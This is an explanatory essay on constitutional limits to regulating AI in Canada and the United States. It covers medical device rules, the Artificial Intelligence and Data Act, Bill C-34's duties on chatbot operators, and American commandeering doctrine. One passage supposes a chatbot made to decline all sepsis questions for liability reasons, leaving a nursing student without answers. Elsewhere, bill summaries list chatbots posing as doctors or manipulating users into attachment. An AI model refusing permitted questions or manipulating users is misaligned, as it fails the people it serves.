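# Regulating AI sellers when lawmakers cannot reach the deployers

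## Why lawmakers regulate sellers when they cannot regulate users

Many countries split lawmaking between a national legislature and provincial or state legislatures, which lawyers call the division of powers. The constitution gives each level its own subjects, and a product and its use can easily fall under different levels. A national parliament may have power over trade, and therefore over the sale of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, while a province or state decides how hospitals, schools and police forces do their work. Canada, the United States and Australia all have some version of this problem, and the European Union has a similar one. Lawmakers who worry about AI being used badly often cannot regulate the people using it, so they regulate the companies that supply it and hope this improves how it is used.

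A public hospital in a Canadian province might want software that warns its staff of sepsis, organ failure that can follow an infection and kills quickly if untreated. The hospital could buy a warning tool, build one if it has the programmers, or have its doctors type a patient's readings into a general chatbot. The provinces hold most of the power over how hospitals and health professionals work, while the federal Parliament has a law on medical devices. That law applies to sales, so it treats the three options quite differently.

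### Buying, building or asking a chatbot

Canada's federal *Medical Devices Regulations* (1998) apply when someone sells a medical device, advertises one for sale, or imports one for sale or for use on patients. An event that makes a law apply is called its trigger. The manufacturer must then identify the device's risks, eliminate those it can, reduce the others, provide protection such as alarms, and tell the buyer about the risks that remain. If the device contains software, the manufacturer must also validate the software's performance.

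Whether the sepsis tool counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it to do. Under the *Guidance Document* (2019) from Health Canada, the federal department that licenses devices, software falls outside the rules only if it meets four conditions. One is that it only supports a professional's decision, which is not the case if it gives doctors a diagnostic output they would not otherwise have. A sepsis alarm would probably fail that condition, and would probably be placed in Class III, the second highest of four risk classes, because a missed alert can kill. The duties under these rules all fall on the manufacturer. The federal rules leave others to decide which wards should run the tool, who must answer an alert, and how fast.

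Da Silva, Flood and Herder (2022), in *Regulation of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, point out that Health Canada can regulate only devices "sold" in Canada, with an exception for some research studies, so a tool that a hospital makes for the ordinary care of its own patients escapes federal scrutiny. Unity Health, a Toronto hospital network, developed CHARTWatch, which monitors inpatients in real time and alerts staff to those at high risk of unexpected death or transfer to intensive care. It is one of more than 50 tools that the network has developed and tested, according to Unity Health's *Empowering Canada's health leaders for the AI era* (2025), which cites a study that found a 26 per cent reduction in unanticipated mortality. Tools that hospitals build without federal review are not obviously more dangerous than tools they buy.

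The line between building and buying is also blurry. Unity Health's *Innovating care experience with artificial intelligence* (2024) describes CHARTWatch as a tool that the network developed in-house and deployed in partnership with a start-up, Signal 1. The Government of Canada's *Food and Drugs Act* (1985) counts distribution as selling even when it is free, so a hospital that gives its tool to another hospital may well be a seller.

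General chatbots are hard to classify under the same Act. An article is a device if someone makes, sells or represents it for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and sellers represent a general chatbot as useful for almost anything. Health Canada's guidance also places chat-based triage software, which directs people to self-care, a pharmacy or an emergency department, outside the device rules. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *A Gap in the Canadian Regulatory Framework for Health-Adjacent Artificial Intelligence Solutions* called it unclear whether products like ChatGPT fall within those rules. The Centre's *The Delicate Balance of Generative AI in Patient-Facing Healthcare* notes that major developers have strengthened their policies against personalised medical advice without professional oversight. These policies may protect patients, and they also give sellers an argument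 that their products are not medical devices.

The same question has come up in the United States over ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that its intended use does include diagnosis from symptoms, and that the Food and Drug Administration should treat it as an unregulated medical device. A product's purpose depends partly on facts and partly on what its seller claims, and a law that relies on the claim gives sellers some control over whether it applies to them.

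A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed is equally badly off under all three arrangements, but the arrangements differ in who owes a duty. A seller is anyone who develops an AI system for others or supplies it to them; statutes also call sellers providers, developers, vendors or manufacturers. A deployer is the person or body that uses the system in its own work, here the hospital. The manufacturer's obligation to validate its software is a seller duty. A law requiring a nurse to examine the patient within an hour of an alert would be a use rule, because it would bind the deployer. When the hospital builds its own tool, there is a deployer but no seller, so a law that imposes duties only on sellers binds nobody.

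### Three ways to lack reach

A lawmaker may be unable to bind a deployer because another legislature has authority over the activity. The treatment of patients in an Ontario clinic, for example, falls largely under Ontario's authority, whoever made the software. This limit is seldom total, because two legislatures can regulate different aspects of the same subject. The constitutional lawyer Benoît Pelletier, writing in Policy Options in 2023, argued that AI as a whole is a matter of "dual aspect" in Canada, meaning that the federal Parliament can regulate it through its powers over trade and criminal law, and the provinces through theirs over property, civil rights and local matters. So Parliament can legislate about AI, but not necessarily about everything a clinic does with it.

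Lawmakers may instead be unable to regulate a deployer because of who it is. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, examined the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a 2022 federal bill that would have imposed duties on those who design and supply high-impact AI systems. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued, according to the law firm Gowling WLG in Chambers, a legal guide. Scassa observed that a federal statute cannot constitutionally regulate provincial governments or their in-house activities. If a private firm and a provincial ministry used identical software to sort job applications, the federal Parliament could have some power over the firm but none over the ministry.

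In other cases, lawmakers have the power to regulate users, but legislation exempts the activity. The 2022 bill excluded every product, service or activity under the control of the Minister of National Defence or the heads of two intelligence agencies. Scassa thought this exclusion was far too broad because it would have covered ordinary office uses, such as recruitment, as well as weapons and spying. The defence department had made headlines in 2020 for contracting for an AI tool to help with hiring.

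An exclusion like that is a choice by the bill's drafters, not a division of powers in the strict sense. Parliament could have regulated its own defence department, and a later Parliament could still do so with an ordinary statute, but it cannot give itself power over a provincial ministry. The distinction is less clear under a treaty. If the members of a union of states agree to keep some activity outside the union's laws, that exclusion is in the same treaty that gives the union all its powers, so it is harder to tell apart from a limit on power and much harder to undo.

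Whether an exclusion covers the buyer or the product matters to sellers too. The bill also exempted federal government institutions, which Scassa read as presumably leaving the supplier's design-stage duties in place while the institution that bought the system owed nothing. The defence exclusion applied to the product itself, which suggests that it would have removed the supplier's duties as well.

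### What makes the seller a convenient target

Sellers are fewer than deployers. One company may supply the same sepsis tool to several hundred hospitals, and a regulator with a small staff can examine one company properly. Sellers also tend to trade across provincial and national borders, and that trade often gives a national legislature its power to regulate. Sellers control the design as well. A hospital can tell its nurses to be careful with a flawed alarm, but usually only the company that wrote the software can remove the flaw.

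A law aimed at sellers can even have a wider scope than one aimed at users. Scassa compared the 2022 bill with Canada's federal privacy statute for the private sector, which applies only to commercial activity. Because the bill's coverage depended on the status of the supplier and not of the customer, it would presumably have covered systems bought by non-profits, political parties and those government departments that it did not exclude. Such a law gives the national lawmaker some say over what these customers can buy, though not over how they behave.

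Legal scholars have studied this manoeuvre for decades under the name of gatekeeping. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, was concerned with cases like that of the accountant whose client commits fraud. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, who applied the idea to internet companies, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought a lawmaker should use it:

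1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers will deter it.
2. Gatekeepers lack sufficient private incentives to stop it on their own.
3. Gatekeepers are able and willing to stop the misconduct dependably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also weighed the cost to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper who must be suspicious of everyone makes life harder for honest customers.

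Kraakman's account fits AI well, with some adjustment. He had in mind wrongdoers whom the law could punish but not deter, whereas the federal Parliament has no power to punish the provincial hospital at all. Another legislature may have that power, so the condition about penalties has to consider every legislature, not only the national one. If the province already disciplines hospitals that ignore their alarms, a federal gatekeeping rule adds less. The hospital is not committing fraud, so "misconduct" also has to be read broadly enough to include a harmful or careless use that the national lawmaker would forbid if it could.

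The condition about reliability matters most, and it is the best yardstick for any seller duty. Suppose a company has tested its sepsis tool only on adults. Software that will not run on a child's record prevents that use whatever the ward wants, while printing "not for children" in the instructions leaves the decision to the ward. But a hospital that finds the software's restriction annoying can build its own tool or use a chatbot, and both may be lawful without triggering federal regulation. Even if every seller of sepsis tools obeyed the law, some children could still be monitored by an untested algorithm.

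How much a seller can prevent also depends on how close it stays to the customer. In Zittrain's account, Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away customers on simple grounds, from chaperones, who can watch and influence what clients do through a continuing relationship. A company that ships a finished program is at best a bouncer, while one that hosts the software, updates it and can see how customers use it could act as a chaperone, at greater expense and with more intrusion. Zittrain expected regulators to push sellers toward the chaperone role as other points of control on the internet disappeared, by asking software authors to write programs they could recall or modify after users had obtained them.

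### The case for rules on use

The seller may still be the wrong party to carry the duty. It mostly doesn't know which patients a hospital admits, how many nurses work at night, or how many false alarms they will tolerate before they stop looking at the screen, all of which the hospital knows. These details matter because the risk can depend on the setting. In Health Canada's examples, software that uses AI to tailor mental health treatment is Class II if it is intended for routine appointments in a clinician's office, but Class III if it is intended for hospital patients in an acute psychiatric crisis. The same code could fall into either class. The manufacturer classifies the software by the use it intends, but the hospital later decides where the software actually runs.

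Da Silva and colleagues note that when a system keeps learning after its release, some of its risks cannot be identified before hospitals adopt it, so a licence based on earlier evidence may be of limited value. They want strong federal review both before and after sale. But such risks show up first in the hospital, and a rule on use can put the duty directly on the hospital.

Seller duties can also burden people who are doing nothing wrong. If a seller fears liability and makes its chatbot decline all questions about sepsis, a nursing student can't get answers either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would therefore shield developers of the most capable general models from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over what users do with them, as an incentive to join a private governance scheme. Developers would remain liable under statutes,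 and in tort for harm from their own use of their models. A statutory duty to validate a sepsis alarm, for example, would still apply.

Falk (2026), in a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, goes further and argues that over-regulation is now the greater danger for generative AI in health care. Falk writes that the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe all signalled that they would send it through their medical device pathways, but each has retreated, and many jurisdictions have settled for self-certification that is "largely performative". This weakens the case for seller duties, because a duty that sellers can meet by assessing themselves may impose costs without protecting anyone. Flood (2025), in *Canada*, a set of slides on device regulation, likewise lists heavy reliance on vendors' risk assessments among the weaknesses of the Canadian regime, along with the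 regulatory gap within hospitals. Falk and Flood see much the same defect, but Falk wants fewer such rules, while Flood, with Da Silva and Herder, has argued for stronger ones.

A lawmaker could also impose no new duties on anyone. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which covers firms that modify other companies' models, lists two ways to do this. Policymakers could clarify how existing tort law applies, or they could publish voluntary guidance, which carries less risk of over-regulation and may help the modifying firms press the original developer for information about risks.

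Most of these arguments assume that a lawmaker can choose between regulating sellers and regulating users, but the federal Parliament in the hospital example doesn't have that choice. In Canada, tort law and the power to tell a hospital how to respond to an alarm are both mainly provincial. Someone who accepts every argument for use rules has a reason to lobby the province, but Parliament can only choose between imposing a duty on sellers and imposing none. The objections therefore matter more to how heavy the seller duty should be and which products it should cover than to whether Parliament should impose one.

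Canada's privacy regulators have asked for rules on both sellers and users of AI in health care. The FPT Privacy Regulators' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026), a resolution of the federal, provincial and territorial commissioners and ombuds, describes a health system that spans all three jurisdictions. Their release on the resolution (October 2026) urges governments to legally require everyone who develops, procures or uses AI in health care to set up proper governance and accountability. The regulators had to address the request to every level of government, which in Canada means fourteen legislatures.

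## Canada: federal power over trade, provincial power over use

The *Constitution Act, 1867* lists the subjects on which each level of government may make laws. Section 91 gives the federal Parliament power over "the regulation of trade and commerce" and criminal law. Section 92 gives the provinces power over hospitals and "property and civil rights in the province", which covers contracts, torts and most regulation of business. A clinic that reads scans with AI, or an employer that screens applicants with it, therefore falls mostly under provincial jurisdiction.

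Judges decide whether a law falls under a federal or provincial head of power by its dominant purpose, which they call its pith and substance. They identify that purpose from the law's text, the circumstances in which legislators passed it and its practical effects. A law with a federal purpose can affect provincial matters and remain valid. Canada's medical device rules, for example, restrict what hospitals can buy, but their purpose is to keep dangerous devices off the market. If Parliament added a rule on how many nurses must answer a sepsis alarm, judges would probably treat it as a rule about managing hospitals, a provincial matter, whichever statute it was in.

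### What counts as trade

Courts have read the federal trade power much more narrowly than its literal wording, which would cover every sale in the country. Administrative Law Matters' *Regulatory Authority in Canada*, an extract from a paper by Paul Daly and a co-author, explains why. Section 91 gives Parliament banking, interest and bankruptcy as separate subjects, which would be pointless if "trade" already included them. A broad reading would also leave the provinces little of property and civil rights to govern. In 1881 the Privy Council, the British tribunal that then heard Canada's final appeals, split the power into two branches: trade that crosses a provincial or national border, and possibly general trade affecting the whole country. In 1916 it rejected a federal licence for insurers because the licence would have stopped a provincial company from selling insurance in its own province.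 A federal licence to supply AI would face the same objection if it applied to a Manitoba firm whose customers are all in Manitoba.

Even federal rules about products can exceed Parliament's power, as in *Dominion Stores* (1980). A federal statute defined grades for apples, such as "Canada Extra Fancy", and made it an offence to use a grade name on apples that fell short of it. Provincial law used similar grades, so a shop that obeyed the province could be charged under the federal act over a purely local sale. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Parliament could not regulate local trade in this way.

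In *Labatt Breweries* (1980), the Court struck down federal beer standards made under the *Food and Drugs Act*, which also governs medical devices. The standards limited the alcohol in anything sold as light beer, and Labatt sold a stronger beer called "Special Lite". The Court found that the standards served no health purpose, and it did not accept that detailed rules for one industry regulated trade in general. So the federal government probably could not define a "certified" diagnostic tool and enforce that label on every local sale, unless it could tie the standard to safety or to trade across borders.

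Parliament has more power over imports. In *Caloil* (1971), the Court let it restrict where dealers could sell imported oil, even within a single province, because the restriction was an integral part of an import policy. Much of the AI that Canadians use comes from American companies, so a federal rule could probably still apply to it, at least to some extent, after it enters Canada.

The general branch is more promising for a technology that turns up in every industry. The leading case is *General Motors* (1989), in which Chief Justice Dickson listed five signs that a law belongs there:

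1. The law is part of a general regulatory scheme.
2. A regulatory agency continuously oversees the scheme.
3. The law concerns trade as a whole and not a particular industry.
4. The provinces, alone or together, would be constitutionally unable to pass it.
5. Leaving out one or more provinces would jeopardise the scheme in the rest of the country.

The list is not exhaustive, and the Court used it to uphold federal competition law. In 2011 it refused to uphold a federal securities act. Parliament might have had the power to regulate the national securities market as a whole, but the act also governed everyday dealings and the competence of professionals in each province, and Parliament could not use the valid parts to justify the rest. Administrative Law Matters notes that the Court wanted a "constitutional gap" for Parliament to fill but did not define the term.

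An AI law could do well on Dickson's list if it regulated the models themselves. A single province can do little about a model that a foreign company offers to the whole country, and a province that opted out could become a base for sellers the others had turned away. Scassa notes a digital precedent in the Federal Court of Appeal's 2020 decision to uphold Canada's anti-spam law under the general branch. But the more an AI law regulates how a lender or a hospital uses its software, the more it resembles the securities act.

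### Forbidding a use and managing it

Under its criminal law power, which doesn't depend on trade, Parliament can forbid conduct by anyone, including hospitals and employers. A valid criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty and a criminal law purpose, such as protecting public safety, health or morality.

Parliament's old ban on making, importing and selling margarine lacked a valid criminal law purpose. In the *Margarine Reference* (1949), nobody was still arguing that margarine was unhealthy. (A reference is a question that a government puts to a court for its opinion.) The Supreme Court concluded that the ban existed to protect dairy farmers, which was a provincial matter. Only the ban on imports survived, under the trade power. A federal ban on AI radiology that was really meant to protect radiologists' incomes would be weak for the same reason. The device rules are more secure, since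 the Court in *R. v. Wetmore* (1983) treated the parts of the *Food and Drugs Act* that protect health and safety as criminal law.

The *Assisted Human Reproduction Reference* (2010) is the most useful precedent for AI in hospitals. Parliament's Assisted Human Reproduction Act banned some practices outright, such as using a person's sperm or eggs without consent, and set up licences and detailed rules for fertility clinics. Quebec challenged much of the act, and the judges split four to four, leaving Justice Cromwell to decide the outcome. He upheld most of the contested bans but struck down most of the licensing system because it regulated nearly every aspect of clinical practice and research in the field. By analogy, Parliament could forbid clinics to use AI for some dangerous purpose, but it probably couldn't license the clinics that use diagnostic AI and tell them how to supervise it.

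In the *Genetic Non-Discrimination Reference* (2020), the Court upheld a federal law that makes it a crime to demand a genetic test, or its results, as a condition of a contract or service. The law binds insurers and employers, whose contracts the provinces normally regulate. It comes close to regulating use, and the decision suggests that Parliament could also ban uses of AI such as emotion recognition in job interviews. But the vote was five to four, and the federal government had argued that the law, which began as a senator's bill, was unconstitutional. Three judges in the majority relied on privacy, autonomy and equality as well as public health, while the other two relied on health alone. An AI ban justified only by privacy or fairness would therefore have had clear support from three of the nine judges.

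A federal trigger doesn't give Parliament control of everything that follows it, either. In the *Impact Assessment Reference* (2023), the Court accepted that Ottawa could assess how major projects such as mines affect federal matters such as fisheries. But it found most of the federal scheme unconstitutional, by five votes to two, because the final decision on a project did not have to be based on those effects and because the act defined them too broadly. Parliament narrowed the act in 2024. If a federal AI law applied because a system had crossed a provincial border, the regulator would still need to tie its decisions to a federal concern, and could not judge whether a hospital should replace its night staff with it.

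These cases show that the usual contrast between sellers and users is a little misleading for Canada. Parliament can sometimes bind users if it is forbidding something harmful. It has much more difficulty setting standards for how they do lawful work, and most rules about the careful use of AI set such standards.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The drafters of the 2022 bill seem to have had these limits in mind. Clause 4 gave the act two purposes. The first, based on the trade power, was to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems through common requirements for their "design, development and use". The second, based on the criminal law power, was to prohibit conduct that might cause serious harm to individuals or their interests.

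The duties applied to a "regulated activity", which meant, in the course of international or interprovincial trade, designing an AI system, developing it, making it available for use or managing its operations. Processing data about human activities for an AI system also counted. The purposes mentioned "use", but the definition mostly described what a seller does. A deployer could be covered by managing a system's operations, and the minister could in some circumstances order those responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it. A customer who only used the product would have had few duties.

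Scassa points out that the trade limit also governed the bill's criminal offences, because they punished failures in regulated activities, and an activity was regulated only if it belonged to trade across borders. She suggests that the act's application would depend on whether the organisation was run for profit and whether it had Canadian customers outside its home province or country. On that reading, the act would not cover a hospital network that built a tool for its own wards. Companies abroad would have to comply once their high-impact systems reached Canadians, perhaps long after they had designed them.

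The bill exempted federal departments but presumably not their suppliers, so it would not have covered a system that a department built itself. Federal departments do have their own rule on use, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees. Scassa thought each province and territory would need its own framework for public-sector AI and for AI activity that stayed within its borders.

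Her statement that Parliament cannot regulate provincial governments is right for most of what they do, but there are exceptions. In *Alberta Government Telephones* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a province-owned telephone company came under federal power because its network crossed borders. The company escaped federal regulation only because the statute's wording did not bind provincial governments.

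In 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments with an initial list of high-impact uses. That December, technology lawyer Barry Sookman noted that the list included employment decisions, health care, access to services, the courts and policing. Most of these are mainly provincial responsibilities. The duties would still have applied to those who supplied or managed the systems, not directly to the public sector. The drafters were therefore choosing which products to regulate based on the provincial work customers do with them, which is about as far as a strategy of regulating sellers can go.

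### Was the bill valid?

Writing in Policy Options, Pelletier judged the bill a valid exercise of the trade and criminal law powers because its aims were so limited. He called it "very timid" on AI, leaving plenty of room for the provinces. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer, saw the same narrowness as a gap. In committee testimony published by openparliament.ca, he said that Parliament had very little jurisdiction over a computer science researcher at the University of Toronto, or over a small company in Nova Scotia that decides to adopt an AI system. The two may well agree about the law, since a bill that is valid because it leaves small local users alone also creates the gap Fraser described.

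Sookman worried that the bill reached too far. Nearly all AI products cross some border or run on a cloud service available across Canada, so restricting the bill to interprovincial trade may not narrow it much. He added that Parliament had never tried to regulate a single ubiquitous technology, such as electricity or the microchip, and that the bill set no minimum level of harm, which made the need for a national law harder to show. He expected the government to defend the bill under the trade power, which he said already supported federal laws on competition, bankruptcy and dangerous consumer products. In health care he foresaw a "scatter gun" result, with federal rules for systems that cross provincial borders and none for those developed and used within one province.

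Researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute thought Parliament had picked the wrong powers. One of them, the lawyer Isaac Gazendam, told Canadian Lawyer that the criminal law basis was precarious because the bill left so much to regulations and officials' discretion. His colleague Alex Macfarlane considered the interprovincial trade basis safer, but said every later regulation would need a rational and functional link to trade across borders. The researchers recommended the general branch of the trade power, or else Parliament's power over matters of national concern.

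Pelletier rejected the national concern route. The Supreme Court requires such a matter to be single, distinctive and indivisible, and beyond the provinces' ability to handle. He thought AI was a bundle of federal and provincial matters. The Court did accept minimum national standards for carbon pricing on this basis in 2021, but carbon pricing is one narrow policy instrument, and AI is much broader. The general trade branch looks more plausible, although it favours a scheme that a regulatory agency oversees. Scassa complained that this bill had no real regulator, only a minister who was also responsible for promoting the AI industry.

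Gazendam's doubt about criminal law is reasonable but not decisive. In *Hydro-Québec* (1997) the Court upheld, five to four, a federal environmental law that left the details of its prohibitions to officials. If Scassa is right that the bill rested mainly on the trade power, it might have survived without criminal law. No court had to decide, because prorogation ended the bill in January 2025. Of these critics, only Sookman wrote after the *Impact Assessment* opinion. That opinion makes it riskier to use a broad federal trigger to regulate provincial activities, so his concern probably carries more weight now than it would have a year earlier.

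### Bill C-34 and chatbots

In June 2026, the federal government tabled Bill C-34, shortly after announcing a new AI strategy that refers to online safety. The law firm Gowling WLG describes C-34 and Bill C-36, on private-sector privacy, as part of the groundwork for a framework meant to build public trust. C-34 deals mainly with social media and does not revive the general duties on high-impact systems. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* says that it would be among the first Canadian statutes to put direct safety duties on the operators of AI chatbots.

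The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service by several conditions, all of which must be met. The system must communicate over the Internet and be publicly accessible in Canada through a website or application. It must converse in natural language, giving adaptive, human-like answers that are not fully written in advance. It must also be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support.

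The last condition depends on what the system can do, not on what its seller says it is for. A company can keep a general chatbot out of the medical device rules by disclaiming any medical purpose, but it could not avoid C-34 by saying the chatbot is not meant for friendship. Regulations may, however, exclude a system that serves only a specified purpose, which might exempt a bank's customer service bot. The bill would regulate a service whose number of users reaches a threshold set by the federal cabinet. Cabinet could also designate a smaller service that poses a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada.

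The duties fall on the operator, defined as a person that "through any means" operates a regulated service. The operator must take adequate measures against the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content, which has seven categories, including content that induces a child to self-harm. It must also guard against the chatbot passing as human, giving advice while posing as a doctor or lawyer, encouraging violence or suicide, or manipulating users into an attachment that may cut them off from other people. It must publish guidelines for users, give them a way to flag failures, and file a digital safety plan with a new Digital Safety Commission. According to Gowling WLG, penalties could reach $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for offences could be higher.

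"Operator" isn't quite the same as "seller". If a company builds a therapy app on another firm's model, the app company seems to be the operator, and the bill's duties on chatbots do not mention the firm that made the model. Mehta (2026), in *Who controls the chatbot?*, likewise argues that the answer under C-34 depends on how the service is built. A hospital that ran a popular companion bot for the public could therefore be an operator and a deployer at once. Most deployments of AI, however, would fall outside the bill:

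| Deployment | Who would owe duties under C-34 |
|---|---|
| A companion app with more users than the threshold | The app's operator |
| A doctor who asks a large public chatbot about a patient | The chatbot's operator, but not the doctor |
| A staff-only assistant in a hospital | Nobody, since the public cannot access it |
| A sepsis alarm, a CV screener or a police face-matching tool | Nobody, since it does not hold conversations |
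| A model that someone downloads and runs offline | Nobody, since it does not communicate over the Internet |
| A small therapy bot | Nobody, unless cabinet designates it |

The bill would give little protection in the doctor's case. An operator whose chatbot pretends to be a physician would breach the rule on posing as a professional, but one whose chatbot identifies itself as AI and then gets a dose wrong would not. The bill probably would not bind a provincial ministry that runs its own public chatbot, because under the federal *Interpretation Act* a statute binds governments only if it mentions or refers to them, and the bill's table of provisions lists no clause binding them.

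Unlike the 2022 bill, C-34 does not declare its constitutional basis. Its purposes clause mentions safety, children's health, and freedom of expression, but not trade. The definition of social media refers to interprovincial or international communication, but the definition of a chatbot service refers only to the Internet. The government could argue that the bill is criminal law aimed at health and safety, or that it regulates communications across borders. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), discussing the bill's definition of hate, says the government's obvious reply to critics is that C-34 is not criminal legislation and jails nobody. That would not rule out the criminal law power, which requires a penalty but not a prison sentence. But Gazendam's objection could return, because the bill leaves key decisions to cabinet and to a commission that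 does not yet exist. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 of them.

Debate on second reading began on October 21, 2026, and the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of November 16 (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By December 5 the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca). The minister, Marc Miller, says he is willing to amend the bill but considers its free-expression safeguards sufficient (Noovo Info, *Ottawa pourrait finalement modifier le projet de loi sur la sécurité numérique*, 2026). His government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass.

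Most of the constitutional criticism concerns the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which limits every level of government. MediaPolicy.ca considers the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s vulnerable to a free expression challenge. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), an advocacy group, wants Parliament to reject the bill and argues that vague duties on chatbots will encourage over-censorship. The text partly supports that complaint. Social media operators need not take measures against harmful content if those measures would unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression, but the corresponding chatbot provisions have no such exception. The Commission would still have to consider freedom of expression when making regulations.

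The division of powers has attracted much less attention. Morin (2026), in *Un débat sur le projet de loi C-34 à Ottawa*, reports that Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Quebec member of Parliament, worries about a federal takeover because protecting young people is a provincial responsibility. His objection has some force against the under-16 ban, which regulates what children may do, but less against a duty on chatbot companies to make their products safer.

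Whether the chatbot duties would work depends partly on the provinces. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must have the chatbot break off the conversation and direct the user to an available crisis service staffed by people, but the bill does not require anyone to run such a service. When Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, urged the committee to pair the bill with better mental health care for young people, MediaPolicy.ca pointed out that provinces regulate those services.

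## United States: federal and state governments that cannot command each other

The US Congress can do most of what Canada's Parliament cannot. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce "among the several States", and since the 1930s the Supreme Court has read this Commerce Clause broadly. *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (Hickey, Adkins and colleagues, 2023), a report from Congress's research service, explains that Congress can regulate economic activity inside a single state if that activity, added up, substantially affects interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress forbid Californian patients to use marijuana that they or their carers had grown at home and that nobody had sold. On that reasoning, Congress could regulate a private hospital that writes its own sepsis alarm and never sells it, and could tell the hospital how quickly to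 respond to the alarm.

Congress's motives hardly matter either. In *McCray* (1904) the US Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on yellow margarine, despite a complaint much like the one that defeated most of Canada's margarine ban. In *Darby* (1941) it accepted that Congress may keep goods out of interstate trade because their use might do harm in the destination state, even if that state has never tried to regulate the use. A federal rule on AI products openly meant to change how customers behave would therefore be much safer from constitutional challenge in the United States than in Canada.

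The commerce power has limits. In *Lopez* (1995) the Court struck down a federal ban on having a gun near a school, and in 2012 it held that the Commerce Clause does not let Congress make people buy health insurance. Neither limit would shield an employer that screens job applicants with software from federal regulation, since hiring is plainly economic activity. When federal law leaves private deployers alone, it is usually because Congress chose to, as when it told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to interfere with the practice of medicine.

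### Orders that Congress cannot give a state

Governments run many of the AI systems that worry people most, such as face matching by police or fraud detection in welfare offices. When the deployer is a state or local government, the rule against commandeering limits Congress, which cannot make a state legislate for or administer a federal programme.

The rule dates from *New York v. United States* (1992). Only a few states had disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, and Congress wanted the others to deal with their own. It offered them money and let the states with sites charge outsiders more, and the Court upheld both incentives. But Congress also required any state that failed to arrange disposal in time to take ownership of the waste or pay the waste's producers for the damage they suffered as a result. The Court struck that part down because it made states choose between owning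 the waste and regulating it the way Congress wanted.

*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from state legislatures to state and local officials. A federal gun law told local police chiefs to make a reasonable effort to check handgun buyers' backgrounds until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. A federal statute that ordered state medical boards to inspect every hospital's AI tools would be unconstitutional for the same reason, even if the inspections were sensible.

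*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) concerned a federal law that forbade most states to authorise sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to do. Seven justices agreed that forbidding a legislature to pass a law is as much an order as requiring it to pass one. The Court explained that Congress can still override state law, but a valid pre-emption provision must rest on one of Congress's powers and be best read as regulating private actors. Congress could have made sports betting a federal offence for everyone, but it had only given orders to the states.

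None of this makes a state immune from federal law. In *Garcia* (1985) the Court let Congress apply its minimum wage and overtime rules to a city's transit system, overruling a 1976 decision that had protected "traditional" state functions. Hickey and colleagues note that the Court has since largely abandoned *Garcia*'s idea that politics rather than judges should protect the states. The wage rules still apply to state employers.

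The most useful precedent for AI is *Reno v. Condon* (2000). States collect names, addresses and photographs when they issue driving licences, and many were selling the data. Congress restricted its disclosure without the driver's consent, and South Carolina challenged the law. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously because it regulated the states as owners of databases, and did not require the state's legislature to pass any laws or its officials to help enforce federal rules against private people. The law also covered private companies that resold the data.

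A state that runs an AI system is in much the same legal position as one that owns a database. If Congress forbade every hospital, public or private, to run an unvalidated sepsis alarm, a state university hospital would probably have to comply. Scassa's point that a Canadian federal statute cannot regulate a provincial ministry's in-house activities has no exact American equivalent, because Congress can often bind a state agency if it binds comparable private bodies too. It is unclear whether Congress can regulate work that no private company does, such as sentencing defendants or deciding who qualifies for food assistance, because the Court in *Reno* did not have to decide whether a law that applied only to states would be valid.

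Enforcement is also difficult because states have sovereign immunity. Congress generally can't use its commerce power to let patients sue a state hospital for damages, even if the hospital broke a valid federal law, but the federal government can sue the state. Counties and cities don't have this immunity, although the commandeering rule does protect them. So a patient might be able to sue a county hospital but not a state university hospital for the same violation.

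### The surveillance product and the police force

*The Federal Government's Role in Local Policing* (Friedman, Harmon and Heydari, 2023) applies these rules to two technologies that American police use widely. Automated licence plate readers photograph passing cars, compare the plates with a list of wanted vehicles, and often store the results as a record of where each car has been. Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. The paper argues that Congress should regulate the quality and capabilities of these tools and the circumstances in which police use them.

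They find no real constitutional obstacle to federal rules on the quality and capability of police technology. Vendors sell the tools across state lines and the tools run over the internet, so Congress could require a facial recognition product to pass tests for racial bias before it ships. Congress could also limit how long a plate reader keeps data about the public and require it to log how police use it. A tool might escape federal regulation only if a police force built it from local parts and ran it entirely within its state, which they think highly unlikely. They argue that these rules would constrain police departments too, because "police cannot use what is unavailable on the market."

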